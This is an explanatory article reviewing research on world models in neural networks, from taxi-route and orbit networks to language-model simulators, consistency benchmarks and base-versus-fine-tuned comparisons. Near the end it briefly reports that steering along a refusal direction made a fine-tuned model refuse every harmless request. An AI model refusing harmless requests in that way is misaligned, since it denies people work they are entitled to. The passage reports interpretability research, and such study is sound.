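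Vafa and colleagues define recovery by a model's outputs, and by that definition the random-walk network still hasn't recovered Manhattan. Their tests, unlike next-move accuracy, correctly predicted that it would be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. But the impossible streets are poor evidence about the map inside the network. In a separate experiment, Beckmann and colleagues pushed the position signal towards a wrong intersection. Every illegal turn this caused was legal at that intersection. A program that follows such a route on the real map would have to add a street that doesn't exist.

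### Networks without a good map

The reanalysis supports the original conclusion about the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on five networks, including two smaller ones from Teoh and colleagues. The intersections column shows the share that the researchers could decode with at least 90% accuracy, and the edits column shows the share for which changing the position worked in most cases.

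| Network | Intersections | Edits | Streets | Routes without illegal turns | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 13% | 15% | 24% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17% | 17% | 12% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94% | 89% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 89% | 82% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 87% | 95% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

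The 13% figure depends on the method. On the shortest-path network, a trained probe identified the taxi's position 92% of the time in a separate test, compared with 54% for the method based on averages. But edits along the probe's directions worked 20.5% of the time, while edits along the averages worked 35.5% of the time. The network's activations contain a lot of information about the taxi's position, but the network uses much less of it to choose turns.

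Both shortest-path networks have a goal compass that affects their turns, and it is only slightly less precise than the other networks' compasses. This may be enough to navigate familiar routes. Shortest paths are also very regular, so a network can predict many turns from the destination and the last few moves. On a random walk, the next turn depends almost entirely on which streets leave the current intersection, so the network has to track its position to predict well.

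The amount of training data can't explain the difference. The network trained on routes with traffic processed about 8.4 billion tokens and the large random-walk network about 4.7 billion, counting repeated passes over the data. The two networks have the same size and architecture. The variety of the routes seems to matter most.

The small random-walk network also shows that a network can navigate better without having a better map. Its map is about as good as the large network's by these measures, and its edits work slightly less often. But it placed the taxi at the wrong intersection in 0.56% of steps on unfamiliar routes, compared with 1.52% for the large network, and it made fewer illegal turns. This may be because it trained on the same data for six passes instead of one.

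### Training a network to predict its next internal state

Teoh and colleagues designed their extra loss to make a transformer carry a compact summary of its situation. Let hₜ be the final layer's activations after token t. A small helper network f receives hₜ and the next token, and predicts the activations that will follow:

ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The full loss has three parts:

loss = next-token loss + λ₁ · distance(ĥₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · KL(p(· | hₜ₊₁) ‖ p(· | ĥₜ₊₁))

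The second part penalises errors in the predicted activations. The third penalises predicted activations that would give different probabilities for the following token than the actual activations would. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two parts. During training, the program treats hₜ₊₁ as a fixed target, so that the loss does not encourage the transformer to make the task easy by giving all activations the same value. The developer discards the helper after training, so the finished transformer runs as usual.

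Unlike the transformer, the helper can't look back at earlier tokens. If it can predict hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and the next token, hₜ₊₂ from hₜ₊₁ and the token after that, and so on, then hₜ must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. Teoh and colleagues prove this for a network that optimises both predictions perfectly. The proof doesn't guarantee that hₜ is compact, since activations that recorded the entire history would also meet this requirement. Experiments are needed to test whether the network merges equivalent histories.

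On random walks in Manhattan, the new objective, called next-latent prediction, raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and success under random detours from 85% to 95%. It also reduced the effective dimensions of the activations from 160 to 53. Training the network to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95% success under detours and nearly as few dimensions, but it did not improve compression.

These scores aren't comparable with those of Vafa and colleagues because Teoh and colleagues trained for longer, used a narrower network with the same number of layers, and tested only destinations within 50 moves, so that failures of long-range planning wouldn't look like gaps in the map. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on the two small networks, most of the advantage disappeared. Compression was 0.56 with next-latent prediction and 0.52 without it, and detour success was 78.5%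 versus 77.5%. The clearest gain was in the share of streets that a probe could decode from inside the network, which rose from 82% to 95%, as one would expect from an objective that trains the network to predict where each move leads. On ordinary text, the benefit was small. For models with 1.3 billion weights, the average score on eight language tests rose from 58.8 to 59.2 at best.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried a related objective on the shortest-path data. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can strengthen links that don't exist. In their toy example, the training data contained only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model that also learned to predict two steps ahead strengthened the nonexistent link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage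 such shortcuts, the researchers trained the predictions for later steps to match the activations the network has when it follows the real route.

With this objective and predictions up to eight steps ahead, 99.8% of the routes were valid, up from 99.3%. Success with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%. But the compression score rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. The small random-walk network, which has about as many weights as the original shortest-path network, reached a compression score of 0.52 with plain next-token training.

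## Testing what carries over to a new task: the planetary orbit model

Someone who knows the map of Manhattan can use it for more than giving directions. If they hear that three intersections are flooded, they can guess which others are, because they know which ones are nearby. A network might use a map to choose turns and still learn a new task as if it had none. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model uses what it has learned on new tasks, by fine-tuning it on small ones and looking at how it generalises.

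A few examples always fit many rules, so every learner has to favour some rules over others. This tendency is called its inductive bias. A model that has learned the state of a domain should favour rules that depend on that state, and an inductive bias probe tests whether it does. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one changes the model's weights.

### Two scores and a toy case

The researchers need a domain whose true states are known. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all inputs leading to the same state share a label. Then they fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled inputs and record its predictions for other inputs. They do this 100 times with new labels and compare pairs of inputs:

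R-IB = share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction

D-IB = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same prediction

R-IB measures whether the model makes similar predictions for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs in different states. The test doesn't score accuracy, because the labels of a few states don't determine the labels of the rest.

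A simple example is a line with two positions. An object starts at position 1, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it where it is. The inputs "stay" and "right, left" lead to position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" lead to position 2. The two positions can be labelled 0 or 1 in four ways, and in this example each labelling occurs once. The table shows what three learners predict when position 1 is labelled 0 and position 2 is labelled 1, followed by their scores over all four labellings.

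| The learner goes by | "stay" | "right, left" | "right" | "right, stay" | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The last move | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (one answer for all inputs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The learner in the middle row has seen the label for "stay" and applies it to every input that ends in "stay", so it splits position 2 and merges part of it with position 1. Even the perfect learner has a D-IB of 0.5, because two positions get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A high D-IB means little without a high R-IB, because a learner that guesses at random would also give different states different predictions half the time.

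### Lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on longer versions of this line and on Othello. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the line to a row of lily pads, with a frog that calls out each jump. All the networks had learned to predict the next token very well. Their top predictions were always legal on the five-position line and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

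The table gives rescaled scores for a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the tokens so far. "Untrained" means fine-tuning started from random weights.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
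| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

In the line task, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. The transformer scored lower than the other networks, which all keep a running summary of their input. In Othello, training on game records gave the transformer no advantage on these scores.

That is surprising, since edits to the internal board of a similar network reliably changed its moves. One reason may be that a coin toss sets the label for each board, so two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give such boards the same prediction, which lowers its D-IB. R-IB doesn't have this problem. The transformer's 0.70 suggests that its activations also carry information about the order of the moves, and that the fine-tuned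 model sometimes relies on this order instead of the board.

Training did help with more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. So the Othello scores are better evidence that a network doesn't rely only on the board than that it fails to represent the board at all.

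The networks were also more likely to wrongly treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. On the line, where the three middle positions all allow every move, the figures were 0.63 and 0.71. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The taxi network similarly placed intersections with the same legal turns close together. Next-token training directly rewards distinguishing boards with different legal next moves, while a difference that matters only several moves later has a weaker effect on the loss.

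### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the star:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers problems that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as the fall of an apple.

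Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of the planets. They divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

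The probe's labels were weighted sums of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses, which together determine the next position under Newton's laws. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output forces. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true force vectors, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

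F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance. Neither did two of the others. As a control, they gave the true states to a simple method that copies the forces from the most similar known cases. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns something even when no short formula fits, so the five different formulas could be poor fits to one set of irregular errors. They still show that the predictions followed no simple law, which is enough to count against the network having a world model.

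The strength of the force is also partly hidden from the network. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, m₁. This equals Gm₂/r², so m₁ cancels and the orbit contains almost no information about the planet's mass. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which visibly move, and the formula was still wrong (m₁/eʳ). The poor force vectors for our solar system are stronger evidence, because the force's direction doesn't depend on mass and the researchers had scaled the strengths within each orbit.

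### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

Fine-tuning might destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared the fine-tuned network with a linear probe on the network's activations before fine-tuning. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the force was much easier to read from the activations than from the positions.

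Fine-tuning had mostly changed the network's later layers, where the planet's speed and distance became harder to decode. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, since every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. That explanation fits the solar system test, which has only one star, but not the test on simulated systems, for which Vafa and colleagues say they drew the star's mass from a range of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

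The linear probe also has limits. Its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the best formula for its predictions contained a leftover sine term as well as a 1/r² term. No experiment tested whether the network uses the force to predict positions. The linear probe shows that information about the force is present, while the inductive bias probe shows that ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't make good use of it. A developer adapting a model to a new task may care more about the second result.

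### What 7,000 unrelated tokens do to a map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the network was trained. Each of the 7,000 tokens starts with its own random vector, so at first the network has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and has to learn this from the data.

Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa and colleagues released and fitted a linear readout to predict the coordinate each token represents from the token's vector, with an R² of about 0.86. If every bin counts equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. The readout turned points on a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, doubling the number of bins made the unexplained share, 1 − R², about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cut it by a little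 more than half.

Liu and colleagues go too far in calling the poor map a "deal breaker". They argue that a network that can't measure distance can't calculate a force that depends on it, but they measured only the vectors that enter the network. Later layers may work out positions much more precisely. Predictions with an R² above 0.9999 would be hard to explain otherwise, and Internò and colleagues were able to read the force from a later layer of a similar network.

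The alternative to tokens is to let the network read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers, with squared error as the loss. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well, and Liu and colleagues found out why. When a network generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth by rounding every prediction to an allowed value. Adding random noise to the past positions during training also limits it, because the network learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With well-chosen settings for both methods, the networks with continuous coordinates and noise predicted better than those with bins at every amount of data tested.

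### Ellipses with a long context, forces with a short one

These networks still did not represent force precisely. Liu and colleagues then changed the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives just the last two positions therefore lacks only the acceleration, which it can get from the force. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue it.

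The researchers trained linear probes on many parts of each network and kept the best result for each quantity. For ellipses, the quantities were the lengths of the long and short axes and a vector giving the ellipse's orientation and elongation.

| Positions in context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The force readout's typical error was about 3% of the spread with the short context and 32% with the long one. Results for intermediate lengths fell between these. Each network contained a fair amount of information about both descriptions, so whether a network is "Keplerian" or "Newtonian" is a matter of degree.

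The two experiments are only loosely comparable. The new data had one planet, one time step and a star that always had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's current position. In the original data the stars' masses varied, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes. They didn't edit the force to see whether the predicted position changed, and they didn't fine-tune their networks on the tasks that the original network had failed. Their results therefore don't show whether the short-context network would pass the inductive bias probe.

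In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a small fine-tuning test, keeping the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction. They fine-tuned each network on 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.337. A network that predicted positions relative to the star, with an extra loss on how its activations change over time, averaged 0.544, the same score that a constant error of 57 degrees would give. The improvement is modest and comes from a single training run per network.

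They also trained networks to output a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of generated orbits from 1.08 to 0.14 AU² over three runs. In a larger comparison, though, angular momentum did better than a non-constant extra target in only three of five runs, so the gain may not come entirely from physical constancy.

### Whether an ellipse is a world model

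Liu and colleagues' networks learned only by predicting positions, and one of them represented force almost perfectly. Prediction therefore doesn't prevent a network from representing forces, but it doesn't specially favour them either. The network with the long context, which fits ellipses, made the more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer choosing between the two by their loss would probably have picked it. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports another of Kepler's regularities in a network trained to predict its own later activations. The frequencies in its activations fell with orbit size almost exactly as Kepler's third law requires, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 instead of −1.5.

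In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the paper, Liu argues that a world model needn't contain Newton's laws. People can predict where a ball will land without calculating any forces, probably by extending its curve. The paper takes the stricter view that scientific understanding requires capturing the mechanism that generates the data.

The network with the long context has a good claim to a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it. A simple readout recovers the size and shape of an orbit, which are facts about the domain that no single position contains. However, no edit has shown that the network uses these facts. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes a program that fits a curve to where Mars appears in the sky on each date from one that calculates the orbits of Earth and Mars and derives Mars's direction from them. Both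 fit data, but only the second contains anything that corresponds to the planets' paths through space.

LeCun's standard, predicting what a change would do, is harder to meet. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit. The star's pull at each point stays the same, so the short-context network should predict correctly once it has two positions from after the collision. The long-context network would have to fit one ellipse to positions from two different orbits. If the star became 5% heavier instead, the short-context network would probably fail too, because it was trained on only one star and had no data showing how force depends on the star's mass.

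## Applying the tests to large language models

The networks that played Othello, navigated Manhattan or predicted orbits each learned one small domain, and researchers knew its true state at every step. Large language models aren't limited to such domains. If a user describes a quarrel with a neighbour over a fence, nobody can list the quarrel's possible states or say which other stories lead to the same state, so researchers can't run the compression and distinction tests.

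The training data also differ. A network trained on random Othello games has little to learn except the board and the rules. Othello is a tiny part of web text, so a language model can have a low average loss without representing a board. But the taxi networks learned a much better map from varied routes than from shortest paths, and web text is extremely varied. Results from small networks could therefore overstate or understate what large models represent.

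Test results may also depend on details of training. Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on street maps and compared pairs of positions with different next steps but the same step after that. The activations for these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 when the networks learned to predict only the next token, and 0.26 when they also learned to predict the token after it.

Finally, a large model can write out intermediate steps, as GPT-6 Astra did in its notes on puzzles. When it does, we can learn little from a correct answer about whether the activations or the notes kept track of the situation.

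### Simulating a household, a laboratory and a shop

Researchers can get around the missing true state by testing a language model on a small artificial world described in text. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate such worlds. Another language model, acting as an agent, typed an action such as opening a drawer, and the simulator had to write the environment's response. This comes close to LeCun's standard because the simulator must predict the results of actions.

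ALFWorld simulates a household, SciWorld simulates a school-level science laboratory, TextWorld is a set of text adventures, and WebShop simulates an online shop. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real program's reply exactly. The table compares the best of seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, given only a prompt, with a small model fine-tuned on 40,000 recorded games per environment (70,000 for WebShop).

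| Environment | Best prompted model, no examples | Best prompted model, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |

Exact matching tests knowledge of the program's phrasing as well as knowledge of the world. GPT-5 scored 13% on SciWorld without examples and 49% with three. Three examples can show how the program's replies are worded, but they can't teach much science, so the prompted scores probably understate what the models know. The fine-tuned scores show what a small model can learn from tens of thousands of games, not what it learned from web text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between implicit knowledge from text and explicit training on interactions. In ALFWorld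 and SciWorld, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, so it had to track changes but didn't have to guess what was in a closed drawer.

The researchers also had agents attempt whole tasks inside the simulation, then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. Small errors evidently didn't accumulate much in the first three, although the ratio compares only totals and could be high even if the replays and the direct attempts succeeded at different tasks. In WebShop, starting the simulation with real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the simulator had apparently learned how the shop works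 but couldn't predict which products it stocked.

The simulator was less reliable when an agent behaved in unfamiliar ways, much as the taxi networks were after detours. It was trained only on GPT-4o's games, and when the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the agent, the ratio fell to 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. The researchers then trained two more SciWorld simulators on 4,000 games each, one using only GPT-4o's games and the other using games by four different agents. The mixed games raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, but GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 6% of replays with one simulator and 10% with the other. The mixed games also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio from 0.87 to 0.75, even though they included Claude's own games. These results therefore support varied training data less strongly than the Manhattan results do.

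In ALFWorld, agents' success rates in the simulation stayed close to the real ones in new layouts and new types of room, so memorised floor plans don't explain the results. In WebShop, agents simulated a purchase before making it and went ahead only if the simulation predicted success. This raised GPT-4o's success rate by 5.5 percentage points, as Li and colleagues (2026) report in the conference version, and GPT-5's by about 2 points.

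### A map that the model doesn't use

These are all tests of outputs. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) also looked at activations, in four fine-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion weights. They placed 16 or 25 common words at random on a grid, so the models can't have seen the map in training. They then showed each model a long random walk, in which every word was next to the previous one on the grid. As the walk went on, the distances between the words' activations generally came to match the distances on the grid.

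The models made little use of this map. They reliably continued a walk with a neighbouring word when it was at the start of their own response, but often failed to reply with a possible next word when the walk was in the user's message, even though their activations matched the grid at least as well in that case.

A second task required more than naming a neighbour. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and then asked about a new word. On the 16-word grid, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time. For a one-step rule, naming a random neighbour from the walk would be correct 33% of the time. When the prompt instead listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so those models could learn the rule from examples if they had a usable map. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if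 a probe can find it but the model doesn't use it for the task.

Copying could explain why a map appears in a model's activations even though the model doesn't use it. Some attention heads copy information about the previous word into the activations for the current one. If the words in a long line have vectors of length 1 that are all at right angles, the vectors contain no map. Adding half of each neighbour's vector to every word's vector raises the cosine similarity to 0.67 for neighbours and 0.17 for words two steps apart, and leaves it at 0 for words further apart. The vectors now reflect the line, although they were only added to their neighbours. The model can continue the walk without this map by retrieving which words followed the current one earlier.

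Reasoning models can write out the map, which might make up for having an internal map that they don't use. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost always right when they received the coordinates, so the difficulty lay in recovering and using the map. Models from late 2026 may do better.

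Language models show a similar weakness on real geography. In *UrbanGeoEval*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions about cities and found that performance varied widely by region and level of detail. When models failed questions with several steps, the cause was often weak basic spatial skills rather than faulty logic. So even if a probe recovers a rough map of the world from a model's activations, the model may be unable to find its way around a city.

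### Editing a step in Claude's reasoning

Large models do use some of the facts they represent. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step route, as in Othello.

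In another test, the model wrote a rhyming couplet. Before it began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

These edits meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's "causal" condition, at least for single facts. But a model can store that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas without representing where either city lies. The couplet shows planning, but only of the model's own text. Neither experiment tests for a connected set of states like the intersections of Manhattan.

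### Consistency as a test

A user who can't see a model's activations can still check whether its answers are consistent. If a model represents a situation, renaming the people in it or describing it in a different order shouldn't change the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. It has 136 families of four prompts, and the prompts within a family test the same simple skill with different details. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front aren't steaming.

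The researchers collected six answers to every prompt from each of 18 models. They calculated how likely a model was to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

Some of that drop comes from requiring 16 right answers in a row. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the probability of getting all 16 right would be 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. If a model instead always got a given prompt right or always got it wrong, with the failures spread randomly over the families, the probability would be 0.97⁴, or 89%. The actual figure of 86% is much closer to 89%, so the best models mostly fail on particular prompts instead of making random mistakes. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from prompts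 that a model sometimes got right.

A model that fails one prompt in a family can usually handle the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed prompt. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They got 78 of 108 answers wrong on that variant, compared with 11 wrong answers in total on the other three.

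This pattern suggests that the model has at least some of the skill, but it doesn't show how the skill works. The failures could come from heuristics that don't cover every case, or from a model that represents space well but misread the picture.

Misreading pictures explains much of the gap. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge classify the wrong answers of all 18 models, and it attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second judge gave 72%. For the five best models, vision questions account for about 57% of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure, based on the scores by category, although they make up only 38% of the families. Spatial questions, some of which also include pictures, account for another 23%.

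Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. A model that has merged two overlapping mugs into one can't recover the second by reasoning longer. Such errors are weak evidence of whether the model can keep track of a situation described in words. The gain on the mathematical tasks suggests that the model does much of the tracking for those tasks in its written reasoning.

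In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model gave the answer to a well-known puzzle even though the prompt had changed a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. These errors are more relevant to the question of lossy compression than the others. A lossy copy of the training text would produce the first kind by replacing an unusual puzzle with the common one it resembles.

The scores shouldn't be read as typical of easy questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. People answered 91% of the original prompts correctly, even though the researchers had removed the ones people found hardest and didn't ask anyone to repeat each answer or solve the variants. Requiring sixteen right answers in a row is sensible for automated work, but people can have a world model without meeting that standard.

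### The argument from achievement

Models that miscount mugs also contribute to major mathematical results. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They also mention a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Such results do not by themselves show that a system has a model of mathematics, or of the world.

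The proofs can't have been merely retrieved from training text, since no one had written them before. They also can't be just plausible imitations of proofs. Chiang's comparison with a blurry photocopy suggests a system that fills gaps with fluent guesses, but a proof checker rejects a proof if even one step doesn't follow. A system could still have produced them by combining known techniques in new ways, as human mathematicians often do. The proofs also don't refute Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, because a checker can verify a formal proof by applying rules to its symbols without knowing what they refer to.

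The proofs don't show how much of the work happens inside the network. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and a network suggests the right next step 10% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof without feedback is 1 in 10⁵⁰. If a checker could confirm after each suggestion whether the step was right, the network would need only about 500 suggestions on average. Real checkers are less helpful because they can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards a complete proof. A successful system therefore needs good judgement about which steps are promising, but that judgement could come from the activations, from long written reasoning, or from trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work.

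A proof is strong evidence of success, but Shea's standard also requires internal states that match the domain. To test for this, researchers would have to look for representations of the mathematical objects in the activations and edit them, as they did with Othello boards.

Success in mathematics also needn't extend to the physical world. Definitions and axioms fix what counts as a proof, so text can contain everything a mathematician needs to know about the objects involved. Text describes a physical scene, such as a kitchen, much less completely. A model that can prove theorems about the equations of fluid flow may still be unable to predict where the water will go when a glass tips over. Similarly, the orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly but couldn't produce sensible forces after fine-tuning.

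*LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) tested physical reasoning more directly, with tasks adapted from research on how people imagine mechanical systems. It asked language models for the mechanical advantage of pulley systems, which is the factor by which a system multiplies the applied force. For example, a load hanging from two sections of rope takes half the force to lift, so the advantage is 2. The models' exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but their estimates tended to rise with the true value. The estimates also depended on the number of ropes and pulleys, and not on irrelevant details such as rope thickness or ceiling height.

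A rule that counts ropes and pulleys could produce that result. In a second experiment, the models compared a working system with a set of unconnected parts and correctly chose the working system as having the greater advantage 84% of the time. Counting parts ignores whether they are connected, so the models must have used something more. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models have internal world models, but they inferred this from the outputs. The models may simply have preferred the drawing that looked more like an ordinary pulley diagram.

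The models' explanations don't help to decide between these possibilities. They treat both systems as connected and calculate the mechanical advantage from the supporting ropes, so they leave out the one difference that determines the correct answer, which is that only one of the systems is connected.

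## Finding what fine-tuning changed inside the model

A model might leave the deciding fact out of an explanation because it represents the situation badly, or because fine-tuning rewarded explanations of a familiar kind. Comparing the model with its base version can help to distinguish these causes. If both versions represent the situation the same way internally but describe it differently, fine-tuning changed only the description.

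### Comparing a model with its base version

The researcher first picks a behaviour, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, and collects prompts that produce it in the model both before and after fine-tuning. The researcher then finds the parts of each version that cause the behaviour, usually by copying activations from one run into another. Fine-tuning normally keeps the architecture, so each component in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, and the researcher can compare how much the two contribute to the behaviour.

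Matching the prompts is harder because a fine-tuned model usually receives its input in a chat template, which base models have had little or no training on. The template is a fixed layout with special markers that show who is speaking. If each model gets the format that suits it, a difference in the activations may come from the format instead of the weights. One check is to also run the fine-tuned model on the base model's plain text, as Khalil and Mourad did for factual recall. Another is to give both models prompts with a few worked examples, which base models can follow.

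*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of about 8 billion weights with their fine-tuned versions. Each prompt gave the model four examples, then a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" to label as true or false. The researchers copied the activations for one token at one layer from the run on a true statement into the run on a false one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the fact affects the answer. In the Llama 3.1 family, the base and fine-tuned maps had correlations of at least 0.98. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps match wherever both contain zeros.

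In Du and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning kept the model's way of separating true statements from false ones but largely changed its way of refusing requests. They found a direction for truth by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. A probe based on the base model's direction classified the fine-tuned model's activations for statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe based on the fine-tuned model's own direction. They found a refusal direction in a similar way, from harmful and harmless requests. Adding the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

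Du and colleagues found that activations for facts nearly always worked when copied from the base model into the fine-tuned one, but often failed in the other direction. They conclude that fine-tuning also develops new representations of facts. They couldn't explain why fine-tuned models are less well calibrated, since a group of neurons known to regulate confidence had barely changed.

### The heads that carry a user's opinion

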